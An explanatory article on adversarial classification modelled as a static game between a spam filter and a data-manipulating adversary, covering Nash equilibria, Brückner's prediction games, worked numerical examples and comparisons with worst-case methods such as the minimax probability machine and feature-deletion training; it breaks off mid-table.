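# Adversarial classification as a static game: Nash equilibria between a learner and a data manipulator

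## Background: training data, manipulated data and the idea of equilibrium

Adversarial classification is the study of machine learning classifiers whose inputs come partly from people who want the classifier to fail. The standard example is the spam filter. An email provider labels old messages as spam or legitimate and uses them to train a program that sorts new messages. Spammers notice that their mail no longer arrives, and change it. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how, once simple statistical filters began to work, spammers added harmless words to their messages and broke up telltale ones with stray punctuation, then found new tricks when providers caught on. Card fraudsters, network intruders and webmasters who want a higher search ranking adapt in much the same way to the systems that judge them.

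Most learning methods assume that the training data and the data the classifier is later applied to come from the same probability distribution. If they do, a spam filter that does well on a large enough sample of old mail should do about as well on next week's mail. Spammers break this assumption by changing their mail in response to the filter. Ordinary drift, such as new products and new slang, also makes old mail a poor guide, and some learning methods allow for it. But as Dalvi and colleagues point out, those methods do not let the change depend on the classifier, whereas spammers would have made different changes if the provider had trained a different filter. The provider therefore cannot first estimate what future mail will look like and then fit a filter to that estimate, because the new filter will change the mail.

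Very small changes to a classifier's inputs can substantially reduce its accuracy. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, added a single word typical of legitimate mail to each spam message in a standard data set, and the accuracy of their filter fell from 0.886 to 0.761. The share of spam it missed rose from about a fifth to about a half. Changing the inputs to a finished classifier is called evasion, as opposed to poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data.

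Dalvi and colleagues gave their simulated spammer more freedom. They took 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages the list had received, and trained a naive Bayes filter, which adds up the evidence from each word as though words occurred independently. The filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages when they were unaltered. When the spammer, who knew exactly how the filter worked, could add up to 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481. A second filter, which they designed for this attack, missed 93 under the same attack. For each incoming message, it estimated the total probability of all the original spam messages that the spammer would have turned into that one, and compared this with the probability that an honest sender had written it. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 messages and the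 second filter missed 164.

The recovery to 93 is impressive, but the conditions favored the second filter. It had the spammer's exact costs and method built into it, and the spammer kept attacking the first filter. Asking how a spammer would respond to the second filter leads to the idea of equilibrium.

### How a classifier learns from data

To classify a message, the provider first turns it into a list of numbers x, called its features. The simplest scheme has one feature for each word in the vocabulary, equal to 1 if the word occurs in the message and 0 if not. A linear classifier has a weight for each feature, and these weights form the vector w. The classifier multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results to get the decision value, w·x. The filter marks the message as spam if this value is positive and lets it through otherwise.

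Suppose "free" has weight 2 and "pills" 1.5, while "seminar" has −2 and "syntax" −2.5. A message with the first two words gets a decision value of 3.5. If the spammer appends the other two, the value drops to −1, although the offer is the same. Naive Bayes also has this additive form, which is why adding words was enough to defeat it. Linear classifiers can use more than individual words, since a feature can be any function of the message, such as a pair of words or a measure of similarity to known spam.

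To choose the weights, the learner needs a measure of error. Write y = +1 for spam and y = −1 for legitimate mail, so that the classifier is right when y(w·x) is positive. The zero-one loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and its average is simply the error rate. Unfortunately, finding the weights that minimise it is computationally intractable in general, as Brückner (2012), in *Prediction Games*, notes, and practitioners use smoother substitutes. One of the commonest is the logistic loss:

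ℓ(w·x, y) = log(1 + exp(−y(w·x)))

A message on the right side of the boundary with a decision value of size 3 has a loss of about 0.05. The loss is 0.69 for a message exactly on the boundary and about 3.05 for one on the wrong side by 3. So the loss grows steadily with the size of the mistake, and even correctly classified messages have a small loss if they are near the boundary.

What the learner would like to minimise is the risk, meaning the expected loss on future mail. Nobody can compute that without knowing the distribution, so the learner minimises the average over n training messages instead, plus a penalty:

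(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(w·xᵢ, yᵢ) + ρ Ω(w)

This is regularised empirical risk minimisation, or ordinary training. The regulariser Ω is typically half the sum of the squared weights, and the positive number ρ sets its strength. Training includes this penalty because the average loss on the training data tends to understate the loss on new data. With enough features, a learner can fit chance patterns in the sample by giving a few words very large weights.

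The logistic loss and the squared-weight penalty are both convex. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph, so it cannot have separate valleys. The penalty is also strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount, and adding the loss to it preserves this property. The sum therefore has exactly one lowest point, which a suitable method that keeps moving downhill will approach. The zero-one loss is flat except for a sudden step, so it is neither convex nor strongly convex.

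### Best responses and equilibria

All of this assumes that the messages xᵢ are fixed. If the spammer changes them, a filter's loss depends on the changes, so "the filter with the lowest loss" is undefined until those changes are specified. Game theory deals with this kind of dependence. A game consists of players, a set of possible choices for each player, and a cost function for each player that assigns a cost to every combination of choices. (Many authors use payoffs, which players maximize; a cost is a payoff with the sign reversed.) Here the players are the learner, who chooses the filter, and the adversary, who chooses the change to the data. In a static game, each player chooses without seeing the other's choice.

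A best response is a choice that gives a player the lowest cost, given what the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best responses to each other. With θ₁ and θ₂ for the two cost functions, the pair (a*, b*) is an equilibrium if

θ₁(a*, b*) ≤ θ₁(a, b*) for every choice a, and θ₂(a*, b*) ≤ θ₂(a*, b) for every choice b.

At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. As Brückner remarks, this definition leaves open how the players would reach the equilibrium.

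A toy game shows that a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies may not exist. The learner's filter can use either of two lists of suspicious words, A or B. The spammer has time to disguise the words on only one list, and the spam passes only if the filter uses that list. If the spam passes, the learner loses 1 and the spammer gains 1; if it is blocked, neither gains or loses anything. The table gives the learner's loss first and the spammer's second.

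| | Spammer disguises A | Spammer disguises B |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter relies on A** | passes (1, −1) | blocked (0, 0) |
| **Filter relies on B** | blocked (0, 0) | passes (1, −1) |

If the filter uses A and the spammer disguises A, the spam passes, so the learner would rather use B. Once the learner switches to B, the spammer would rather disguise B. The learner then prefers to switch back to A, and the spammer to disguising A, which returns them to where they began. In each of the four cells one player wants to move, so no cell is an equilibrium.

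Dalvi and colleagues found a cycle of this kind in a richer setting. They let the filter and the word-adding spammer adapt in turn over many rounds. The two never settled, and the filter's performance kept switching between two levels. The harmless words that the spammer added in one round became common in spam, so a filter fitted to that spam stopped treating them as signs of legitimate mail. The spammer then dropped them, and a round later the filter went back to treating them that way.

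The word-list game does have an equilibrium if the players may randomise. A pure strategy is one definite choice, such as "rely on A", and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over such choices. If the filter relies on A with probability p, disguising A succeeds with probability p and disguising B with probability 1 − p. When p is above one half, the spammer does best to disguise A every time. The learner should then never rely on A, which contradicts p being above one half. The same argument with A and B swapped rules out p below one half. When p is one half, both disguises succeed half the time, so the spammer has no reason to prefer either. The same reasoning shows that the spammer must also disguise each word with probability one half. The only equilibrium is therefore for both players to choose between A and B with equal probability, and half the spam gets through.

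This game has an equilibrium once mixed strategies are allowed, and *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) proves that the same is true of every game with finitely many players and finitely many pure strategies. The proof constructs a continuous rule that takes any combination of mixed strategies and shifts each player's probabilities towards the pure strategies that would have served that player better. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this rule must leave some combination unchanged. At that combination no player has a better strategy to shift towards, so it is an equilibrium. The theorem does not directly cover a linear filter, because its weights are real numbers and can be set in infinitely many ways. However, such a filter can rely partly on list A and partly on list B without randomizing, so the game may still have a pure equilibrium.

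### Opposed and partly opposed interests

The word-list game is zero-sum because the two players' costs add up to zero in every cell. In such games the learner can choose more simply, by finding the highest expected cost it could face under each strategy and taking the strategy for which this is lowest. This is the minimax strategy. If the learner always relies on the same list, its worst-case cost is 1. If it relies on A with probability p, its worst-case expected cost is the larger of p and 1 − p, which is smallest when p is one half. This is also its equilibrium strategy, found without considering the spammer's motives. Nash observed that in any two-player zero-sum game, the equilibria are exactly the pairs of strategies that are "good" in the older minimax sense.

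Planning for the worst case can fail to give an equilibrium strategy when the spammer has costs that are not gains to the learner. Suppose that disguising list B garbles the sales pitch and costs the spammer 2, while a delivered message is still worth only 1. Disguising B now loses money whatever the filter does, so the spammer always disguises A. The learner's best response is to rely on B, and this pair of choices is an equilibrium in pure strategies in which no spam passes. A learner who planned only for the worst case would still choose between the lists by tossing a coin, and would let half the spam through to guard against an attack that would lose the spammer money.

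In real conflicts, the two sides' aims are often only partly opposed. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) gives the example of a fraudster who wants to profit from stolen account details. The email provider wants to catch spam while blocking almost no legitimate mail. These aims conflict, but one side's gain does not equal the other's loss, so the game is not zero-sum. Without the zero-sum assumption, the learner must know, or guess, something about what the adversary wants.

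### Origins of the approach

Rios Insua and colleagues trace game-theoretic work on adversarial classification to a 2004 paper by Dalvi and colleagues, which gave the players separate interests. The spammer gained from delivered spam and was penalized for each change to a message, while the filter was penalized for errors of both kinds. Dalvi and colleagues stated that an equilibrium always exists if every change either carries a penalty of one unit or is impossible, but computing it requires the exact probability of every message. They left the general question open and mainly studied a single move by each side. A separate line of work, which assumed a worst-case adversary, began with classifiers by Lanckriet and colleagues in 2002 and El Ghaoui and colleagues in 2003. Between 2006 and 2010, several groups extended it to adversaries who delete features or transform them at will. In *Nash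 Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, Brückner and Scheffer (2009) dropped that line's zero-sum assumption. They let both players move at once, with cost functions that are "not necessarily antagonistic", and looked for conditions under which the game has exactly one equilibrium and for algorithms that find it.

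## The static prediction game: two players, their choices and their costs

In a static prediction game, two players each move once, at the same time. The learner chooses the weights w of a linear classifier, and the adversary chooses how the data will change between training and use. Brückner and colleagues call the adversary the "data generator", because it stands for everyone who sends mail, honest or not.

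The game starts with a training sample D of n messages x₁, …, xₙ and their labels y₁, …, yₙ. The messages came from a probability distribution p. The adversary's move is to turn p into another distribution, ṗ, which produces the mail that the filter will later sort. (A dot marks whatever the adversary has changed.) In practice, spammers do this by rewriting the templates that networks of hijacked computers use to generate mail.

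### Costs that nobody can compute

Ideally, the learner would choose w to minimise its expected loss on the new mail:

E[c₋₁(x, y) ℓ₋₁(w·x, y)]

The adversary has an expected loss too, and also pays for changing the data:

E[c₊₁(x, y) ℓ₊₁(w·x, y)] + Ω₊₁(p, ṗ)

Both expectations are over messages drawn from ṗ. The subscripts −1 and +1 stand for the learner and the adversary and are unrelated to the labels. Each player has its own loss function ℓ and its own weighting function c, which gives how much each message matters to that player. Ω₊₁ is the adversary's penalty for turning p into ṗ.

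Neither player can calculate these costs, because nobody knows ṗ when the choices are made. Brückner decided against treating the conflict as a Bayesian game, in which players assign probabilities to whatever they do not know. That would have required a probability model of future mail and made the game model far more complicated. Classifiers that model the whole data distribution also generally predict less well than those that learn the boundary between the classes directly.

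Brückner applies the adversary's change to the old messages. For example, if spammers are about to swap one set of words for another, the learner can work out what its old spam would look like after the swap. Each message xᵢ becomes a new message ẋᵢ and keeps its label yᵢ. The new messages and their labels form the transformed training sample Ḋ, which represents the adversary's move from here on.

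The real test messages come from ṗ after both players have committed themselves, so Ḋ is not test data. Ḋ has the same number of messages as D and the same share of spam, and each of its messages derives from an old one. The game therefore cannot represent a spammer who only doubles the volume of mail, and it does not easily accommodate a newcomer with a new product. Brückner suspected that such newcomers had undermined another method, which reweighted old mail to resemble new mail, because the old spam might advertise watches and the new spam drugs. In the game, the adversary could turn an advertisement for watches into one for drugs, but it would be penalized for every changed word, whereas a real newcomer who sells drugs faces no such penalty.

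### The two cost functions

With Ḋ in place of the unknown distribution, the costs become sums that a computer can evaluate:

θ₋₁(w, Ḋ) = Σᵢ c₋₁,ᵢ ℓ₋₁(w·ẋᵢ, yᵢ) + ρ₋₁ Ω₋₁(w)

θ₊₁(w, Ḋ) = Σᵢ c₊₁,ᵢ ℓ₊₁(w·ẋᵢ, yᵢ) + ρ₊₁ Ω₊₁(D, Ḋ)

The first line is the ordinary training objective, except that it uses the changed messages ẋᵢ instead of the originals and gives each message its own weight. If the adversary changes nothing and all weights are equal, the learner's problem is the same as ordinary training.

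The instance weights c₋₁,ᵢ and c₊₁,ᵢ are positive, and each player's weights add up to 1. A player who cares equally about all messages gives each a weight of 1/n. An email provider might use unequal weights, since blocking a legitimate message can lose it a customer, while a missed spam message uses processing and storage that depend on the message's size. The weights stay fixed when the adversary alters a message, so in this model the provider's storage costs don't rise when a spammer pads a message with extra text.

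The learner's regulariser Ω₋₁ is the usual squared-weight penalty, ½‖w‖². Here it also allows for the fact that Ḋ is only a guess at future mail based on a limited sample. The adversary's regulariser is the average squared distance between old and new messages:

Ω₊₁(D, Ḋ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ½‖ẋᵢ − xᵢ‖²

This measure represents how much disguising the message damages it. An advertisement without the words "free pills" is likely to sell fewer pills. The measure is crude, because it treats removing a link to the shop as no more damaging than removing "the", but it is simple and has the convexity the theory requires.

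The positive numbers ρ₋₁ and ρ₊₁ set the strength of the two regularisers. A large ρ₊₁ heavily penalises the adversary for changing the data, and in the limit the adversary does not change the data at all. When ρ₊₁ is small, it can rewrite its messages with almost no penalty.

Brückner and colleagues concluded that ρ₊₁ is difficult to estimate without labelled mail from the future or some other knowledge of the adversary. They trained filters on 400 messages from the oldest part of each of four email collections and compared settings on 400 somewhat newer ones, hoping that the spammers would have adapted a little in between. On the newer messages ρ₊₁ made almost no difference to the filter's score, although the settings mattered much more on the still later mail used for testing. For Nash logistic regression, their version of the game with logistic losses, they chose ρ₊₁ = 8 for all four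 collections.

### Why the adversary's loss ignores the label

The learner's loss depends on whether the filter is right. The adversary's loss depends only on whether the message gets through. A spammer loses when the filter blocks spam, and an honest sender loses when it blocks a legitimate message. Since the adversary stands for both, Brückner and colleagues penalise it for every positive decision value, whatever the true label. In the logistic version, the learner keeps the ordinary logistic loss. The adversary's loss, with z = w·ẋᵢ for the decision value, is:

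ℓ₊₁(z, y) = log(1 + exp(z))

| Decision value z | Learner's loss if spam | Learner's loss if legitimate | Adversary's loss, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (let through) | 3.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 (on the boundary) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 3 (blocked) | 0.05 | 3.05 | 3.05 |

In the 2009 version, by contrast, Brückner and Scheffer penalised the adversary whenever the filter was right, including when it let a legitimate message through. The penalty on legitimate mail was harmless because the adversary could alter only spam, so the loss on legitimate mail depended on w alone and could not influence what the adversary did.

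These costs determine how the adversary will disguise a message. If all weights are 1/n and no outer limit on the changes gets in the way, setting the derivative of θ₊₁ to zero gives

ẋᵢ = xᵢ − (1/ρ₊₁) · s · w, where s = 1/(1 + exp(−w·ẋᵢ))

So the adversary uses fewer words with positive weights and more words with negative weights, in proportion to the size of each weight. The factor s, which lies between 0 and 1, is near 1 for a message the filter would still firmly block and near 0 for one that passes easily.

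The earlier filter has weights of 2 for "free", 1.5 for "pills", −2 for "seminar" and −2.5 for "syntax", so a message containing the first two words has a decision value of 3.5. If ρ₊₁ is 2, the adversary cuts "free" from 1 to about 0.55 and "pills" to 0.66, and raises "seminar" from 0 to 0.45 and "syntax" to 0.56. The decision value falls to about −0.2 and the message just gets through. If ρ₊₁ is 8, the decision value falls only to about 1.7. The message stays blocked because the penalty for changing it further would outweigh the adversary's gain.

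The theory needs a continuous range of choices, so the adversary in the game can make changes that a real spammer cannot, such as adding 0.45 of a word. Brückner and colleagues expect this extra freedom to make the learner somewhat more defensive than it should be, though less so than if it planned for the worst case.

An honest message that contains only "seminar" and "syntax" has a decision value of −4.5. Here s is about 0.01, and even with ρ₊₁ at 2 no word changes by more than about 0.013. The adversary can rewrite honest mail but has almost no reason to. Brückner and colleagues found the same when they computed equilibria of the logistic game on real messages. In mail from an email provider, the adversary added an average of 22.5 words to each spam message and deleted 31.2, but added only 0.7 words to each legitimate message and deleted 1.0. In the other three collections, the average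 legitimate message gained and lost at most 0.4 words. This is roughly how people behave, since few honest senders other than newsletter publishers write with spam filters in mind.

### One player for all senders

In practice, many senders send mail and many providers filter it. Brückner merges all the senders into one player and all the providers into another, assuming no competition within either group. The argument for merging the senders is that they all want their own mail delivered, and one sender's success does not hinder another's.

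If that is true, merging them is harmless. With the squared-distance penalty, each term of the adversary's cost involves only one message, so the adversary minimises the total by minimising the cost of each message separately. If n senders had one message each and faced the same filter, they would make the same changes.

But spammers can compete with each other. Two who sell the same pills want the same buyers, and one may benefit when the filter blocks the other. The cost of sending one message then depends on how the other sender has disguised theirs, and the two no longer want to minimise the same total. The merged player leaves out this rivalry.

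The model can more easily include some differences in the senders' costs. Doubling the weight c₊₁,ᵢ of a message has the same effect on its disguise as halving ρ₊₁ for that message alone, so the model can represent some senders as keener to get through than others. But the learner would need to know which messages come from the keener senders, and the weights cannot represent differences in kind. For example, a fraudster may need to keep a particular link in the message, while an advertiser may need to keep the name of a product.

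A game can also model honest senders separately from the adversary. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) have the defender face an attacker with some probability and otherwise an ordinary user, who makes no strategic choices and whose behaviour is drawn at random from a distribution that both players know. The attacker receives a reward that depends on the attack, even if the defender detects it, and incurs a fixed penalty when detected. This model suits users who never think about the filter, and the defender does not have to guess their costs. However, it cannot represent a newsletter publisher who rewords an issue to avoid being blocked.

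*Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners* (2018) treats the learners as separate players. They choose models that predict a number instead of a class, and a single attacker then alters the inputs to pull the predictions towards its own target. The exact game is hard to analyse, so the paper replaces the learners' costs with upper bounds. The resulting game has exactly one symmetric equilibrium, in which all the learners choose the same model. A single merged learner would not necessarily choose that model. The game is also of a different kind from Brückner's, because the attacker moves second. Brückner left open whether his models could be extended to three or more competing parties, and how that would affect their accuracy and computing time.

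### Why the game is not zero-sum

Legitimate mail is the clearest reason the game is not zero-sum. When the filter blocks a legitimate message, the learner and the adversary both lose, and in the logistic version their losses are equal before weighting. The learner and the honest sender both want the message delivered, whereas in a zero-sum game any gain for one player is a loss for the other.

The two players may also weight the same messages differently. Brückner and Scheffer considered a provider that deletes detected spam after a while but has to store everything else. They made the provider's weight for each message proportional to the message's file size, and set the spammer's weight to 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate messages. Letting through a very large spam message would therefore hurt this provider more than letting through a small one, but the spammer would gain the same from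 both.

The adversary's cost also includes a penalty for disguise, which is not a gain for the learner. Brückner and Scheffer point out that this keeps the game from being zero-sum even when the two losses are exact opposites. In that case, however, the game still has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game. The learner's penalty on large weights does not depend on Ḋ, so subtracting it from the adversary's cost does not change the adversary's best responses. Similarly, subtracting the adversary's penalty from the learner's cost does not change the learner's best responses. After both subtractions, the two costs add up to zero. Dritsoula and colleagues likewise found that their game, which is not zero-sum, is strategically equivalent to one that is.

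A learner whose losses are exactly opposite to the adversary's can still use minimax reasoning if it includes the adversary's cost of disguise in the calculation. This adjustment does not work for the logistic game, because the two players' losses on spam are not exact opposites and their losses on legitimate mail are identical.

### Equilibrium and the case for playing it

An equilibrium of the prediction game is a pair (w*, Ḋ*) of mutual best responses. The learner would get w* by training on the transformed sample Ḋ*, and Ḋ* minimizes the adversary's cost when the filter is w*. The provider computes both but needs only w*, which it uses to filter real mail.

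The existence of such a pair is not yet a reason to use it. Brückner and colleagues argue that playing an equilibrium is rational when four assumptions hold:

1. Both players act simultaneously.
2. Both players know both cost functions and all the choices open to each side.
3. Each player seeks its own lowest cost.
4. The game has exactly one equilibrium.

Simultaneous moves are plausible when neither side can see what the other is preparing. Email providers and card companies do not publish full descriptions of their defences. Brückner gives the example of a provider that filters the mail its own customers send. A spammer with an account there has to guess what the filter is like before sending, because a wrong guess is likely to get the account blocked. The provider has to guess as well, since other providers may block its servers if too much spam gets out. If the spammer can study the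 filter first, a game in which the learner moves first is a better model.

Brückner treats a conflict that goes on for years as a series of separate single-round games. His reason is that neither side can accept losses now in order to win later. Spammers typically rent a network of hijacked computers for one campaign and want that campaign to make money, and a provider cannot let its filter fail this month to learn something useful for next month. What happens in one round can still enter the training data for the next.

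The second assumption is the least realistic of the four. The learner would have to know ρ₊₁, which Brückner and colleagues could not estimate from their data. Both cost functions are also sums over the training sample, so the spammer would need access to the provider's archive of mail to know them fully. In one experiment, Brückner and colleagues relaxed the assumption by having the adversary compute its move from a separate sample of 400 messages from the same period.

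Rationality here means only that each player tries to minimize its own cost. A spammer who would accept a loss to hurt the provider violates this third assumption, and Brückner and Scheffer warn that the equilibrium filter may then leave the learner with a higher cost than a filter designed for the worst case.

The fourth assumption is needed because the players cannot coordinate. Suppose (w*, Ḋ*) and (w′, Ḋ′) are both equilibria. The learner may choose w* while the adversary chooses Ḋ′. Each choice belongs to an equilibrium, but w* need not be a good response to Ḋ′, and the costs to both players can be arbitrarily high. In the logistic game, strong enough regularisation prevents this by guaranteeing a unique equilibrium.

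## How an equilibrium classifier differs from ordinary and worst-case training

Ordinary, equilibrium and worst-case training can all use the same cost function for the learner, θ₋₁. They differ in the data on which they evaluate it:

- Ordinary training chooses the w that minimises θ₋₁(w, D).
- Equilibrium training looks for a w* that minimises θ₋₁(w, Ḋ*), where Ḋ* itself minimises θ₊₁(w*, Ḋ).
- Worst-case training chooses the w for which the largest value of θ₋₁(w, Ḋ), over every Ḋ the learner considers possible, is as small as it can be.

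Ordinary training solves one minimisation problem on data that stay fixed, whereas at equilibrium the classifier and the data depend on each other.

Worst-case training also lets the data depend on the classifier, but it leaves out the adversary's own cost θ₊₁. It assumes the adversary makes the change that hurts the learner most, whether or not the adversary gains from it. Without that cost, the adversary could replace every message with anything, so the learner has to limit the possible changes.

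### A one-message example

Suppose the training sample is a single spam message with a single feature, x = 1. The decision value is wẋ, with no constant term (intercept) added. Both players have logistic losses and both regularisation strengths are 1, so the costs are

θ₋₁ = log(1 + exp(−wẋ)) + ½w²

θ₊₁ = log(1 + exp(wẋ)) + ½(ẋ − 1)²

Ordinary training holds the feature ẋ at 1. Setting the derivative of the learner's cost θ₋₁ with respect to w to zero gives w = 1/(1 + exp(w)), so w ≈ 0.401. The learner's cost is 0.593 if the message is unchanged. But the adversary's best response to this classifier is to lower ẋ to about 0.769, which raises the learner's cost to 0.631.

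At equilibrium both derivatives must be zero at once:

w = ẋ/(1 + exp(wẋ)) and ẋ = 1 − w/(1 + exp(−wẋ))

The solution is w ≈ 0.346 and ẋ ≈ 0.803. These values satisfy both equations: wẋ is about 0.278, so the first gives 0.803/2.320 ≈ 0.346 and the second gives 1 − 0.346/1.757 ≈ 0.803. The learner's cost is 0.624.

In a zero-sum version, the adversary maximises the learner's loss minus the cost of moving ẋ away from 1, log(1 + exp(−wẋ)) − ½(ẋ − 1)². The learner's condition is the same as before, but the adversary's becomes ẋ = 1 − w/(1 + exp(wẋ)). Solving the two conditions together gives w ≈ 0.360 and ẋ ≈ 0.847.

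The harshest version lets the adversary delete the feature at zero cost. For any positive w, the worst case is then ẋ = 0, where the weight only adds to the penalty, so the learner's best choice is w = 0. The table compares the four classifiers, and its last column uses the adversary's true cost function θ₊₁ for all of them.

| Training | w | Message assumed in training | Learner's cost if the message stays at 1 | Learner's cost after the adversary's best response |
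|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.401 | 1 | 0.593 | 0.631 |
| Equilibrium | 0.346 | 0.803 | 0.595 | 0.624 |
| Zero-sum, with a cost of change | 0.360 | 0.847 | 0.594 | 0.625 |
| Worst case, with free deletion | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The first three rows differ only slightly, and all three classifiers still block the message after the adversary changes it. The equilibrium classifier does slightly worse than the ordinary one if nobody touches the message, but better if the adversary responds. A learner who could commit first would get a slightly lower figure in the last column by using an even smaller weight, so equilibrium does not guarantee the lowest possible figure.

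The classifier with w = 0 blocks nothing and does worse here than ordinary training, because it guards against a deletion the adversary would not choose. Against the equilibrium classifier, deleting the feature would lower the adversary's loss by about 0.19 but incur a penalty of 0.5 for damaging the message.

The zero-sum adversary changes the message less than the self-interested one because the learner's logistic loss is steep only for messages on the wrong side of the boundary. When spam has a positive decision value, lowering that value slightly helps the spammer more than it hurts the learner. An adversary that wants to harm the learner therefore has less reason to alter blocked spam than one that wants to get its spam through. However, the zero-sum adversary would keep altering spam that already passes easily, and it would push legitimate mail towards being blocked. Whether a zero-sum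 model makes the learner more cautious depends on which messages are in the sample and how heavily the model penalizes changes to them.

### The minimax probability machine

Worst-case models differ mainly in what they hold fixed. *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification* (Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues, 2002) fixes only the mean and covariance matrix of each class, and the distributions may otherwise have any shape. The covariance matrix describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. The paper's classifier, the minimax probability machine, minimizes the highest possible error rate under these conditions.

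This sounds hard to compute, because there are infinitely many distributions to consider, but a classical type of inequality settles the matter. If the boundary lies d standard deviations from the mean of a class, measured in decision values, then at most 1/(1 + d²) of that class can be on the wrong side. Some distribution reaches this limit. The learner therefore wants the boundary to be as many standard deviations as possible from both means. For a given w, the best it can do is to make the two numbers equal, and then

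d = (distance between the two means)/(sum of the two standard deviations)

Choosing w to maximise this ratio is a convex problem that takes about as much computation as training a support vector machine, a standard method for finding a boundary with a wide margin on either side.

Suppose that, before the learner sets the threshold, legitimate mail has a mean decision value of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and spam has a mean of 6 with a standard deviation of 2. Then d = 6/3 = 2, the boundary goes at 2, and the filter classifies at least 80% of each class correctly. If both distributions were normal (bell-shaped), that figure would be about 97.7%. The guarantee is much lower because it must also hold for distributions such as one where a fifth of legitimate messages sit exactly on the boundary and the rest have the value −0.5. This distribution has the right mean and standard deviation,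 but it is hard to see why anyone would want to produce it.

In *Minimax Probability Machine*, the first account of the method, Lanckriet, Bhattacharyya and colleagues showed that assuming normal distributions leads to the same boundary and changes only the predicted accuracy. For normal data, then, the worst-case assumption makes the guarantee pessimistic without harming the classifier. Their tests on five standard data sets were consistent with this. With a linear boundary, the guaranteed accuracy on breast cancer data was 84.4% and the measured accuracy 97.2%; on diabetes data the guarantee was only 31.2%, worse than chance, but the measured accuracy was 73.8%. The results were comparable to those of support vector machines. Maldonado, López and colleagues, in *Bayes-optimal minimax probability machines*, still think the worst-case assumption may suit nearly normal data badly, and have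 adapted two later variants of the method to such data.

None of this tests resistance to a spammer, since the test data came from the same source as the training data. The 80% guarantee also holds only if the means and covariances stay the same, and a spammer who adds harmless words to every message changes the mean of the spam class. Lanckriet and colleagues did allow for some error in the means and covariances, but they were concerned with error from estimating them from a sample.

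### Classifiers that expect features to disappear

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, limit the change itself. Their adversary may set as many as K features of each message to zero, choosing different features for different messages. The learner uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x)), which is zero when a message is on the right side of the boundary and y(w·x) is at least 1.

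For a fixed classifier the most harmful deletion is easy to find: the adversary removes the K features that contribute most to the right answer. Take the weights from earlier, with 2 for "free", 1.5 for "pills", −2 for "seminar" and −2.5 for "syntax". With K = 1, spam containing "free" and "pills" loses "free", and its decision value drops from 3.5 to 1.5. A legitimate message containing "seminar" and "syntax" loses "syntax", and its value rises from −4.5 to −2. If s stands for the total contribution of the deleted features, the worst-case loss is

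max(0, 1 − y(w·x) + s)

The learner minimises the sum of these losses plus the usual penalty on large weights, which is a minimisation with a maximisation inside it. Globerson and Roweis replaced the inner maximisation with an equivalent minimisation, turning the whole task into a single convex problem. But with n messages and d features, this problem has on the order of n times d variables, while a support vector machine needs about n + d.

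A classifier trained this way avoids relying on any one feature. In an artificial test with 20 features, one much more informative than the rest, Globerson and Roweis deleted the informative feature from a growing share of the test data. The error of an ordinary support vector machine rose steadily, while that of their classifier hardly changed. They also trained classifiers to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits, using 50 examples of each digit, and then deleted random pixels from the test images. Their method again lost less accuracy than the support vector machine. For distinguishing 4 from 7 with 50 pixels missing, increasing K, the number of deletions assumed in training, helped only up to about 25. Random deletions do less harm than worst-case ones, so a learner that expects 50 random deletions should train against fewer than 50 worst-case deletions.

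On a standard collection of spam, the classifier beat the support vector machine even when the test messages were complete. Globerson and Roweis suggest that the mail may have changed over time, or that the support vector machine may have overfitted its 50 training messages. If overfitting was the cause, the gain came from better regularisation and had little to do with an adversary.

### The dispute over pessimism

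Brückner and colleagues accept minimax reasoning when the two cost functions are directly opposed and the learner knows both. Otherwise, they argue, the worst-case assumption is "overly pessimistic" because the learner gives up accuracy on likely data to guard against changes that nobody has a reason to make. For example, neither the sender nor the spammer benefits from deleting "syntax" from a legitimate message.

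When Brückner and colleagues compared equilibrium filters with a feature-deletion filter on email, they removed this oddity by allowing deletions only from spam. Their worst-case adversary could delete up to 25 words per spam message. Because deletions carried no penalty, it deleted between 23.9 and 24.8 words on average, depending on the collection.

Worst-case training does not require the learner to know what the adversary wants. Globerson, Teo, Smola and Roweis defend it on this ground in a chapter of *Dataset Shift* (edited by Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2008). They concede that real spammers may not know the filter's details, which would make them weaker than the adversary in the model. But a classifier that can handle the worst deletion of features can handle any other deletion too, and the learner does not need a theory of how deletions arise. The same classifier can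 also handle failed pixels in a camera, where there is no adversary.

This is a serious argument, given how hard Brückner and colleagues found it to estimate even the single number ρ₊₁. But worst-case training protects only against the kinds of change included in its model. The feature-deletion classifier, for example, has no guarantee against a spammer who adds words, as the simulated spammers did in Dalvi and colleagues' experiments. Worst-case training requires assumptions about what the adversary can do instead of what it wants, and those assumptions may also be wrong.

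The less pessimistic model is not always easier to solve. Globerson and his co-authors considered a weaker adversary that must delete the same K features from every message. They found no more efficient way to train against it than trying every possible set of K features.

A learner can also choose an approach between ordinary and worst-case training. *Adversaries With Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) describes the opponent by a utility function, which gives its gain for each combination of true and predicted class. The learner lists the utility functions it thinks possible and prepares for the worst opponent on the list. If the list contains every possible utility function, this is the same as ordinary adversarial training, because the worst opponent is one that gains from any error. If the list contains only an opponent that never gains anything, the method is the same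 as training without an adversary. The opponent still acts after seeing the classifier, so the result is not a Nash equilibrium. The paper's experiments measure how much it helps to know an adversary's aims.

One experiment used neural networks trained to sort small photographs into ten classes of animals and vehicles. Some opponents gained only when the network mistook an animal for a vehicle or the reverse. The table gives the accuracy of one type of network.

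| Trained to resist | Unaltered images | Opponent who wants animal–vehicle mix-ups | Opponent who wants any error |
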